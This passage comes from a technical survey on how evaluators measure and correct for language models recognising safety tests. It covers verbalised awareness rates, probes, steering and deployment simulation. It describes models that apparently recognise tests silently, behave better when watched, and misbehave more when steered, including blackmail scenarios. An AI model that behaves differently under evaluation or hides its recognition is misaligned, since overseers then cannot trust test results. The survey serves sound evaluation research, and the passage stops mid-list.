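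The rate of mentions also depends on which attempts the evaluator counts. When a model refused or said that it suspected a test, the simulator could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Suppose it makes three attempts and the model mentions a test only in the first. The rate is zero if the evaluator counts only the last attempt, 100 per cent if a mention in any attempt counts, and 33 per cent if the evaluator averages all three. Counting only last attempts shows how convincing the simulator can become, but it understates how often the model suspected a test.

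No model sabotaged the research. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of them judged every one to be a false alarm. This is some evidence of good behaviour, though a model that sabotages research only when confident that nobody is watching could have produced the same result.

### Recognising more tests and mentioning fewer

The institute later tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Anthropic published the results in February 2026 in the model's system card, a report that accompanies its release.

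| Measurement | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Called a single test conversation an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 detected more tests than Opus 4.5 when asked, even though it mentioned far fewer of them. Counting only mentions would therefore make it seem worse at recognising tests.

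The rise from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent probably exaggerates the improvement. Opus 4.6 may have been readier to answer "evaluation", including about real conversations. That readiness does not affect the comparison of two conversations, where the rise was only from 72 to 80 per cent. If both kinds of question draw on the same evidence, and its strength follows bell curves of equal width for tests and real conversations, better discrimination alone would have raised the 12.5 per cent to about 22 per cent. The rest of the increase would come from a greater readiness to suspect a test. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often each model calls a real conversation an evaluation.

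Anthropic reports that its own investigations also found high rates of unverbalised awareness, and concludes that Opus 4.6 is not consistently forthright about what it recognises. That wording suggests concealment, though a model may also leave a test unmentioned for more innocent reasons. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, predicts that later models will mention tests less often, partly for strategic reasons and partly because tests will be too obvious to them to need working out in words. The three percentages cannot show which explanation is right.

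How often a model mentions that it is being tested also depends on the test, so it makes little sense to compare two models' rates unless they come from the same test. Apollo Research, another outside group, examined early versions of Opus 4.6 and saw so much verbalised awareness that it declined to give a formal assessment, although the institute had found a rate of 2.3 per cent. The scenarios differed, and the versions may have too. Sonnet 4.5's rate was at least 26.5 per cent in the institute's case study but 11.4 per cent in the comparison with Opus 4.6, so something in the scenarios or the counting must have changed.

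A model may also mean different things by "test". Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes raised the possibility of a test when it had to query an empty database or prove a false theorem. Suspecting a trick question is different from suspecting a check on whether the model will do harm, so a search for mentions of a test should count the two separately.

### Probes and statements in six models

If models recognise tests without saying so, their activations may still reveal it. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They took deployment prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and evaluation prompts from standard test sets.

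They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random evaluation prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Choosing the best layer from dozens inflates this figure somewhat, and the AUC was below 0.5 in several layers of the Olmo models. However, random directions did not separate the prompts as well, so the large number of activations does not fully explain the result.

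The probe's score was a poor predictor of whether a model would mention the test. The researchers collected 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and had GPT-5.4 grade them for signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no signs, and nearly all the rest showed only weak or ambiguous ones. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade never exceeded 0.19 in any layer of any model.

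Part of the reason is that mentions were so rare. If a share p of answers contains a mention and the probe ranks all of those prompts above the others, the rank correlation is still only about

√[3p(1 − p)].

The maximum possible correlation is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1 per cent of answers had some sign of awareness, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17 per cent did. The highest correlation in the study, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, is almost half the possible maximum. But random directions reached 0.134 in the same model, and they did better than the probe in four of the six models. The study gives no good reason to think that the probe predicts which prompts will lead a model to mention a test, though with so few mentions it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

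The results also do not prove that the models silently recognised the prompts as tests. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt in the Olmo models even before they were trained as assistants, although less well than afterwards. At that stage a model has only learned to continue text, and any such model represents mathematics problems differently from chat messages.

### Does the probe detect a test or a layout?

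Test questions often come in a fixed format, such as four options labelled A to D, while real users write more loosely. A probe that detects multiple-choice questions would therefore seem to detect tests. Devbunova (2026) checked this by varying format and origin separately in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*.

She trained one probe in the usual way, on test questions in their standard format and casual messages from real users, matched for length. She then applied it to real users' messages that another model had rewritten as test questions, and to opening lines from a set of dialogues designed for testing. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The figures are the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

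| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in standard format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual messages from real users | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' messages rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the prompts' format almost perfectly, regardless of where the prompts came from. Rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not formality. It also classified every prompt from two well-known collections of harmful requests as deployment. An evaluator relying on it would have concluded that the model could not recognise any safety test.

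This is strong evidence that high accuracy on ordinary test sets does not validate a probe, but weaker evidence about what the model recognises. A sensible reader would also suspect a test if a user's question arrived as a multiple-choice item. The 94.5 per cent figure measures errors about where the prompts came from, and the probe may still be right about how the model understands them. Similarly, a single casual line from a dialogue may contain nothing to suggest a test.

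The second probe's success is hard to interpret for a related reason. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources as its training data. The probe could therefore have learned the peculiarities of each source, such as the style of the model that rewrote the users' messages, without learning anything general about tests. The experiment also used only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

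Heidari and colleagues answer that their probe avoids the problem because the prompts in each of their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic. That helps in building the probe, but they measured its accuracy on honesty questions and chat messages that, as they acknowledge, still differed from each other in all three respects. The probe may have separated them by a difference unrelated to recognising a test.

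### A model trained to mark tests silently

Neither study could show whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. Knowing that a prompt came from a test set is not enough, because the model may have treated it as an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues tried to address this by training a model to output a symbol when it recognised a test.

Researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol in its answers but not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

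The symbol worked partly as intended. When a standing instruction identified the model as a member of the fictional family, it marked over 99 per cent of its answers on two multiple-choice tests and 15 per cent of its answers to WildChat messages. Adding that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the rate to below 1 per cent everywhere. The training also shows how easily a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the trained model marked nearly every answer but mentioned a test question in only 17 per cent of its reasoning, compared with 34.5 per cent for the original model.

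The symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, and did not cover the kind of recognition that matters most for safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model sometimes wrote that someone might be checking its behaviour, but the trained model marked only 5 per cent of its answers. When told explicitly that it was being evaluated, it marked 94 per cent. So the model could use the symbol there, but seldom inferred the need for it from a harmful request alone. On simulated jobs with computer tools, it almost never used the symbol, even when told.

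Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They tested linear probes and two newer methods. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words the activations make more likely, and an activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. All the methods came from the original model, so none contained information about the symbol.

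| Method | Median AUC over four sets of prompts, best version |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.63 |

These figures are generous, because they come from the best of many versions of each method. Again assuming bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 that falsely flags 10 per cent of unrecognised prompts would catch only about a third of the recognised ones. Results also depended on the prompts. The Jacobian Lens reached an AUC of 0.82 on WildChat but 0.52, close to guessing, on requests containing cues that suggest a test.

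One of the probes used the 16-pair method that Heidari and colleagues had copied from earlier work. Its median AUC was 0.49. It reached 0.93 on one set of prompts, but that set had the same format problem, because the first word of each prompt, "Answer" or "Make", was enough to predict the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

The methods may have failed because they cannot detect recognition even when the cues are conspicuous, as Donnelly and colleagues conclude. Alternatively, the symbol may be an imperfect sign of recognition, so a method could be right about recognition and still fail to predict the symbol. The lack of symbols on tool-using jobs, even when the model had been told about the evaluation, supports the second explanation for those jobs. Either way, evaluators still lack a method with demonstrated reliability, and the study covers only one model.

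### Which measurements to combine

It is best to start by asking the model, because a model that cannot pick out the test when asked directly is unlikely to do so while busy with something else. Success is less informative than failure, because it shows only that the model could have recognised the test during the work. The evaluator should pair each test conversation with a real one on the same kind of task, try several wordings of the question, and randomise the order of the two conversations. A result near chance means little without enough pairs. Distinguishing an accuracy of 62 per cent from chance with 80 per cent power takes about 130 independent pairs, and distinguishing 55 per cent takes about 780.

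If the model recognises the test, the evaluator should rerun ordinary tasks in the test environment, as the institute did. If the model recognises these as tests too, the cue is probably in the environment, which better simulation can improve. If it recognises only the dangerous tasks as tests, the cue is probably in the tasks themselves, and the remaining options are to find real examples of such tasks or to measure how much recognition changes the model's behaviour.

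Searching the model's reasoning takes little effort and is worth doing in every test, because an explicit statement is the most direct evidence that the model recognised the test while working on it. The evaluator should fix the amount of reasoning, count suspicions of a trick question separately, and say how repeated attempts are counted. A probe is optional and requires access to the model's activations. Before trusting one, an evaluator should check that it still works when real requests are formatted like tests and tests are formatted like real requests. Given the evidence so far, a probe's score is better for choosing which conversations people should read than for estimating how many tests the model recognised.

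A fall in the verbalised rate needs particular care when a developer compares two versions of a model. If the model mentions a test only when it has recognised one, then

rate of mentions = rate of recognition × share of recognitions that it mentions.

Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11 per cent of tests, which could mean that it recognised 22 per cent and mentioned half of those. Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3 per cent. It may have recognised 4.6 per cent and still mentioned half, or recognised 46 per cent and mentioned one in twenty. Shorter reasoning, or training that discourages talk of tests, can lower the rate of mentions even if the model recognises just as many tests.

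The fall shows that the model now writes fewer such statements in that test, so evaluators get fewer warnings that a result may be unreliable. It is also evidence that the model recognises tests less often if the model gets worse at identifying the same tests when asked, and if nothing in its training or settings would have made it write less about them. Opus 4.6 got better at identifying them, so its 2.3 per cent figure is no reason to trust its test results more than those of Opus 4.5.

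## Separating a safety effect from a change in test behaviour

When a new model scores better on a safety test, the developer needs to know whether it behaves better or has only become better at recognising tests. Write a for the share of tests that the model recognises, m_r for its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and m_u for its rate in the tests it does not recognise. Then

measured rate = a × m_r + (1 − a) × m_u.

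Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the tests it recognises (m_r) and 10 per cent of those it does not (m_u). If it recognises a fifth of the tests (a = 0.2), its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 per cent. If further training raises a to 0.7 without changing m_r or m_u, the measured rate falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per cent. That is almost half the earlier rate, but the model still misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not recognise a test.

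A change in recognition can also hide an improvement. Suppose training cuts m_u from 10 to 6 per cent but lowers a from 0.7 to 0.2. The score rises from 4.4 to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 per cent, so the model looks worse after training.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. In that case *m_r* is higher than *m_u*, and training that raises *a* worsens the score.

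An intervention can change a model's score by changing how often the model suspects it is being tested. The new score is misleading only if that suspicion changes in tests and not in deployment, because a model that suspects a test just as often in real conversations will behave the same way there.

### Training that teaches the test

Ordinary training can change how often a model mentions tests. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its training stages. The versions differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, yet it mentioned tests nearly twice as often, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* also found a large rise in mentions after reinforcement learning,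 and little difference between the two earlier stages of training. A model can mention tests more often without recognising them more often, so these results are only suggestive evidence that *a* rose.

In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) deliberately taught three open-weight models what AI evaluations look like. They fine-tuned the models on about 106 million tokens of generated documents describing seven traits of evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder text and unusually broad access to a computer system. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use tools, the refusal rate rose from 9.7 to 30.7 per cent for Nemotron and from 8.0 to 22.7 per cent for Qwen3.

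The third model, GLM 4.7 Flash, refused less often after the training (43.4 per cent, down from 50.0). Its results also show why the study needed a comparison model. In the Agentic Misalignment simulated scenarios, its rate of harmful actions fell from 18.7 to 8.3 per cent, but fine-tuning on random web pages instead lowered it to 8.0 per cent, so the documents about tests reduced GLM's harmful actions no more than random web text did. Nemotron's rate fell much further, from 39.7 to 2.8 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for a comparison version with different fine-tuning.

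Deckenbach and colleagues interpret the gains as a response to learned features of evaluations. Another possibility is that reading millions of words about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas makes a model more cautious everywhere. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests (12.2 per cent, up from 4.5), which fits both explanations equally well because those requests also came from a test set. All of these scores come from benchmarks, so they cannot separate the two explanations on their own.

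### Why it doesn't help to discard responses that mention a test

Keeping only the responses in which the model does not mention a test fails to isolate the safety effect if the intervention changes when the model mentions tests. Suppose a model recognises half of the tests, with m_r and m_u still at 2 and 10 per cent. Training changes none of these rates, but it reduces the share of recognised tests that the model mentions from 80 to 20 per cent.

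| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and mentioned | 40% of responses | 10% |
| Recognised but not mentioned | 10% | 40% |
| Not recognised | 50% | 50% |
| Misbehaviour in all responses | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Misbehaviour in responses without a mention | 8.7% | 6.4% |

The full set of responses correctly shows no change. Discarding those that mention the test produces a false improvement of more than 2 percentage points, because the remaining responses now include many in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

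The comparison can fail even if a model mentions every test it recognises. Imagine that half of the tests are blunt requests, with 2 per cent misbehaviour when the model does not recognise them, and the other half are disguised requests, with 18 per cent. At first the model recognises a fifth of each kind, so the responses without a mention have a misbehaviour rate of 10 per cent. After training it recognises 80 per cent of the disguised requests and still a fifth of the blunt ones. The remaining responses are now mostly blunt requests, and their rate is

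(0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 18) / 0.5 = 5.2 per cent.

The model responds to each kind of request it does not recognise exactly as it did before. The evaluator has made the same mistake as someone who judges cloud seeding by comparing only seasons with equal reservoir levels, even though seeding changes those levels.

When Deckenbach and colleagues counted only responses that did not mention a test, the refusal rate was still higher after training, by an average of 8.9 points for Nemotron and 9.1 for Qwen3. So the gains do not depend on the model writing that it is in a test. The filtered figures cannot show how much of the gain came from the model recognising a test without saying so, since the training may also have changed which responses passed the filter. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts without such mentions, and wrote that this was "far from enough"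 to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

### Two models under two sets of cues

A better design tests the model with and without the intervention, and runs both versions with the test cues raised and with them lowered. This gives four rates and two estimates of the effect:

effect with cues raised = new model's rate − old model's rate, both with cues raised

effect with cues lowered = new model's rate − old model's rate, both with cues lowered

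interaction = effect with cues raised − effect with cues lowered.

| Old model, cues raised | Old model, cues lowered | New model, cues raised | New model, cues lowered | Interaction | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 0 | Behaviour improved, and cues make no difference |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 0 | Both versions behave better when the test is obvious, but the improvement is the same either way |
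| 10% | 10% | 2% | 10% | −8 | Behaviour improved only when the test is obvious |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 13% | −6 | Behaviour improved when the test is obvious and got worse otherwise |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 5% | +5 | Behaviour improved where an obvious test would not show it |

The effect with cues lowered is usually the one the developer wants, and the interaction shows how misleading an obvious test would have been. The interaction should not be reported alone, because it depends on the scale used. If training halves the rate in both conditions, from 4 to 2 per cent in one and from 10 to 5 per cent in the other, the interaction is +3 percentage points, although the proportional effect is the same.

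These readings assume that lowering the cues works equally well on both versions. Suppose that, with the cues lowered, the old version still recognises 10 per cent of the tests and the new one 50 per cent. If m_r is 2 per cent and m_u is 10 per cent for both, the difference in recognition alone gives the old version a score of 9.2 per cent and the new one 6.0 per cent, which looks like a real improvement of 3.2 points. The evaluator should therefore measure recognition in all four conditions. The result is most convincing if neither version can recognise the low-cue test even when asked.

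Detecting an interaction also takes more data than a simple comparison. Detecting a fall from 10 to 6 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 720 independent responses from each version. To show that this fall occurs only when the test is obvious, the evaluator needs about 1,600 responses in each of the four conditions, or 6,400 in total. The number is higher if several responses share a prompt.

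Deckenbach and colleagues published figures from a comparison close to this design. One of their benchmarks, Triggers, has hypothetical and realistic versions. If the hypothetical version contains more test cues, training that works only through recognising tests should raise refusals more on that version than on the realistic one.

| Refusal rate before and after training | Hypothetical | Realistic | Interaction |
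|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 47.0% → 55.5% | 68.0% → 68.5% | +8.0 |
| Qwen3 | 31.0% → 46.0% | 45.0% → 60.0% | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 63.0% → 63.0% | 71.5% → 76.5% | −5.0 |

Here a higher number is safer, so a positive interaction means a larger gain when the request is hypothetical. Only Nemotron shows the expected pattern. The rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 responses. If so, every interaction has a standard error of about 7 points, and none of the three is distinguishable from zero. The hypothetical wording also changes more than just the test cues. All three models refused hypothetical requests less often even before the training, perhaps because such requests seem to have no victim.

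### Changing the prompt

The most direct way to reduce the cues that it is a test is to make the test more realistic, for example by replacing an implausible company name or filling an empty folder. The request itself should stay the same, because an evaluator who replaces a suspicious task with an ordinary one measures how the model behaves on a different task.

That restriction can leave little to change. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether open-weight models recognised Agentic Misalignment as a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. The UK AI Security Institute had the same experience with its sabotage tests, where the simulator was convincing but the tasks were not. In the open-weight models, removing instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated test awareness, even in capable models. But a model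 that no longer reflects on its situation may also think less about the harm it could do.

Evaluators can strengthen the cues by telling the model that it is in a test, but this does not always work. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark tests it recognised, and it almost never marked simulated jobs, even when told that it was in a test. Telling the model may also act as an instruction to be careful, which would raise the old model's refusals for a reason unrelated to recognition.

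Changes in the prompt may reveal more than the model's written reasoning does. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a draft posted for criticism, examined about 32,000 responses from six models. Prompt framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of a test in the reasoning did.

### Editing the reasoning

Someone who controls how a model runs can stop it partway through its reasoning, add or delete a sentence about being tested, and let it continue. The prompt stays the same, so any change in behaviour can't be due to a different prompt.

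Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence about being evaluated into the reasoning of eight open-weight models and, for comparison, an unrelated remark about the model's own thinking. They used four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. The sentence about evaluation had almost no effect on any set when it was inserted a third of the way through the reasoning. It had a larger effect at the very start, where it moved political answers 11.3 percentage points towards taking no position. Deleting mentions of evaluation that the models had written themselves had small effects. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models often settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so the mention does not cause the answer.

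Deleting a mention was also hard because many models wrote a new one, and the researchers often reached their limit of 20 attempts. The responses they obtained without a mention may therefore come disproportionately from prompts on which the model was least sure it was in a test.

Effects were larger in other experiments. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. Aranguri and Bloom found that the sentence about the test changed whether Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, complied with harmful requests.

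Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, offer one reason for the mixed results. A model that suspects it is being tested may think the user is checking either what it can do, such as following complicated instructions, or what it is willing to do. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests from the FORTRESS collection, and another model sorted the responses.

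| What the model wrote about a test | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its capabilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |

Averaged by prompt, responses that mentioned a capability test complied 32 percentage points more often than those that mentioned a safety test. The evaluator therefore needs at least two values of a. Suppose the model suspects a capability test in 20 per cent of responses and a safety test in another 20 per cent, and that these suspicions cause the differences in the refusal rates above. The compliance rate is then 54.7 per cent. Removing all suspicion of capability tests would raise it to 56.3 per cent, and removing all suspicion of safety tests would raise it to 63.7 per cent. An evaluator could report either change as halving the model's awareness.

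To examine cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri replaced a sentence in responses that had not mentioned a test. They tried 11 replacement sentences and report that 10 shifted compliance as predicted. The largest contrast they highlight, between "follow complex instructions" and "my ability to refuse", was 21.9 points. They write in the results section that capability sentences reduced compliance, but in the discussion that these sentences reduced refusals. The discussion matches the prediction, so they probably confused compliance with refusal in the results section. They also chose the 55 requests that provoked the most mentions of tests, so the effect on typical requests may be smaller.

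### Why these experiments disagree

The test questions explain part of the disagreement. Kimi K2.5 was one of the eight models Knecht and colleagues tested. Its safety answers barely changed in that study, but it reacted clearly in the FORTRESS experiment. The models in the larger study rarely gave unsafe answers, so recognising a test could not make them much safer. Qwen3-32B complied with the selected FORTRESS requests more than half the time, so its answers could change substantially.

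Averaging across models and sentences hides effects. Qwen3-32B produced most of the safety effect that Knecht and colleagues found. On political questions, one model moved 26 points towards left-leaning answers while others moved towards taking no position. The sentences Knecht and colleagues inserted did not distinguish capability tests from safety tests.

The rest of the disagreement comes from treating a model's mentions of being tested as if they were its recognition of the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams took models trained to write code differently in tests and regenerated their reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. A Nemotron model still showed a gap of 7.0 points between tests and deployment, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model showed a gap of 65.3 points. Editing the reasoning can therefore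 have little effect on behaviour even when recognising the test has a large one.

This does not mean that silent recognition has large effects in ordinary models, because Montoya and colleagues used models whose trainers had given them a reason to behave differently. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* found that models of this kind usually mention nearly all the tests they recognise, and that silent recognition became significant when they had to answer without reasoning. The small effects of edited reasoning are good evidence that the sentence "this may be a test" seldom changes an answer by itself, but they do not show how much the underlying recognition changes it.

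### Steering a model away from the test

Steering tries to change the recognition directly. The evaluator finds a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts suggesting a test from prompts suggesting deployment, as for a linear probe, and then adds some of that direction while the model runs. If h is the list of activations, v̂ is the direction towards deployment with length 1, and α is the strength, then

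steered activations = h + αv̂.

In the earlier two-activation probe example, v̂ = (0.6, −0.8) and a prompt at (2, 5) scores −2.8. Steering with α = 3 moves the activations to (3.8, 2.6), which raises the score to 0.2. The average evaluation prompt scored −4.2 and the average deployment prompt 0.8, so the steered prompt's score is now much closer to the deployment average.

Hua and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model whose test behaviour they knew because they had trained it in. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model was taught to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) in evaluations but not in deployment, and that any contact with a fictional evaluation company meant an evaluation. Steering towards deployment reduced the type hints even when the company's name was still in the prompt. This is the best evidence that steering can uncover behaviour that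 a model shows only outside tests. But type hints are a simple, harmless habit, and a model's reasons for hiding sabotage might be harder to suppress.

Anthropic uses steering on its own models before release. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, and the model often recognised them as tests. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, Anthropic then identified internal features that had become more active during alignment training, several of them related to fake or suspicious content, and steered against them. With some of these features suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, at a rate closer to that of the older Claude Sonnet 4. The misbehaviour rate with steering was reportedly about 8 per cent.

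If steering removed all recognition and did nothing else, 8 per cent would be an estimate of m_u. If the model had recognised every test and steering removed only half of that recognition, m_u would be 16 per cent. If steering also increased misbehaviour in some other way, m_u could be well below 8 per cent.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from three families of scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic expected that in the remaining cases it recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic later used steering again for the Claude Mythos system card. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a second-hand account, reports that suppressing directions linked to test awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse, but its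 summary of that result gives no rates.

### When steering changes behaviour by another route

Steering may make a model misbehave more by damaging its safety training, even if evaluation awareness plays no part. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* provides the clearest evidence. The researchers found individual neurons in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, whose activity changed when its output mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their usual values for other text almost eliminated the mentions but also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

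Refusals also fell on questions where the model did not mention a test either with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the intervention but left untouched the part of the neurons' output along a direction known to control refusal. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but refusals partly recovered. By comparing the two interventions, the researchers attributed 48 to 57 per cent of the fall in refusals to the first intervention's direct effect along that direction. The loss of written mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent, and possibly none. Silent recognition accounted for at most the remaining 39 to 47 per cent. Attributing the whole fall to recognition would therefore have exaggerated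 its importance at least twofold in this model.

Steering has a similar problem if its direction overlaps with refusal. Adding αv̂ moves the activations along a refusal direction r̂ by α(v̂ · r̂). With a strength of 3 and an overlap of 0.3, the shift is 0.9, even if the model's view of the test does not change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines this with directions for traits such as openness, which have no obvious link to refusal, and warns that they can interfere with safety training. The evaluator can subtract the overlapping part,

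corrected direction = v̂ − (v̂ · r̂)r̂,

but refusal may depend on more than one direction, so this may not remove every side effect.

Results from larger models raise the same concern. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a study by Read and colleagues (2026) in which unrelated directions had as much effect as those designed to suppress awareness. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a partly AI-written news summary by Smith, the team copied Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. One comparison direction came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many mentions of a test. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably detected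 real test behaviour.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four of Anthropic's steering strategies on Kimi K2.5. Only one, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with the model's awareness of being tested. A new strategy could raise or lower this awareness, but harmful behaviour fell in both cases. The change in awareness cannot easily explain this result, because raising and lowering it should not both make the model safer. The steering probably affected harmful behaviour by some other route.

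### Controls for steering

Evaluators can compare the steering direction with random directions of the same length, but these are a weak control because a random direction among thousands of activations barely overlaps with anything meaningful. In a reader's replication quoted under *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a steering direction raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while random noise raised it to 24. The book-shelf direction in GLM-5 had a much larger effect than the random noise, although it was just as irrelevant to the test. Directions built from unrelated pairs of sentences are therefore a stricter control.

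*SteerCheck* (2026) examines another kind of control, made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between the original prompt pairs before averaging them. This keeps the style and topic of the prompts, but can also keep the direction it is supposed to remove. If all the pairs differ in nearly the same way, random signs mostly shorten the average, and restoring its length gives back the original direction or its opposite.

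Whichever kind the evaluator chooses, reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 comparison directions, all with smaller effects than the awareness direction. The same minimum applies to the untreated areas used to check a synthetic control.

**Graded strengths.** If steering works by reducing the model's recognition of the test, recognition should fall as the strength increases, and behaviour should change with it. Steering the other way should have the opposite effect, unless recognition is already near 0 or 100 per cent. In GLM-5, the effect on behaviour sometimes reversed as the strength increased, so a result at any single strength is hard to trust. Very strong steering breaks the model, and Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B at some settings. Evaluators should report these failures separately, because an empty response contains no misbehaviour but is not safe behaviour.

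An average can also hide inconsistent effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard steering method moved behaviour in the wrong direction on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. The evaluator should therefore check the effect on each prompt, sampling enough responses to tell a real reversal from chance.

A steered model should still solve ordinary problems about as well as before. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists less coherent text and reduced capability among the known side effects of steering. The GLM-5 team checked mathematics and the use of software tools. Passing such checks is not enough, because fixing the neurons in QwQ-32B directly weakened refusal without changing accuracy on general tests.

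Before relying on a steering method, the evaluator should try it on a model trained to behave differently in tests, as Hua and colleagues did. The method should bring out the hidden behaviour in that model, but should not produce it in a second model that had similar training and learned no hidden behaviour. Without the second model, a method that makes every model misbehave would appear to work.

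The two-by-two design itself provides some protection, because a side effect of the same size in both versions cancels out. If steering's side effect raises the two versions' rates from 10 and 6 per cent to 13 and 9 per cent, the difference between them is still 4 points.

The cancellation fails if the intervention changes how strongly the model reacts to steering. Heidari and colleagues found that in the OLMo 3 models, the direction separating tests from deployment was almost identical across three later stages of training, but steering along it had a larger effect with each stage. An evaluator should therefore apply the unrelated directions to both versions too. If these directions add 3 percentage points to the old model's rate and 7 to the new one's, both models measure 13 per cent, which hides a real fall from 10 to 6 per cent.

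Making a prompt more realistic can alter the task, and steering can damage the model's refusal mechanism, but neither method has the other's weakness. If both lower recognition and both show an improvement of about 4 points, a side effect is an unlikely explanation. If the improvement remains with realistic prompts but disappears under steering, the realistic prompts may still contain cues that the model recognises, or the steering may have weakened the new model's safety training. Steering along the unrelated directions helps to decide between these explanations, because it should also remove the improvement if the safety training is merely fragile.

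## Forecasting behaviour after release and checking the forecast

A developer whose earlier model is already in use can start from real conversations, whereas realistic prompts and steering both start from an artificial test and try to make it harder to recognise. In deployment simulation, the new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with the old one. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how the new model will behave after release, which the developer can later check against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI on four models of the GPT-5 series.

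### The five steps

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and record the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
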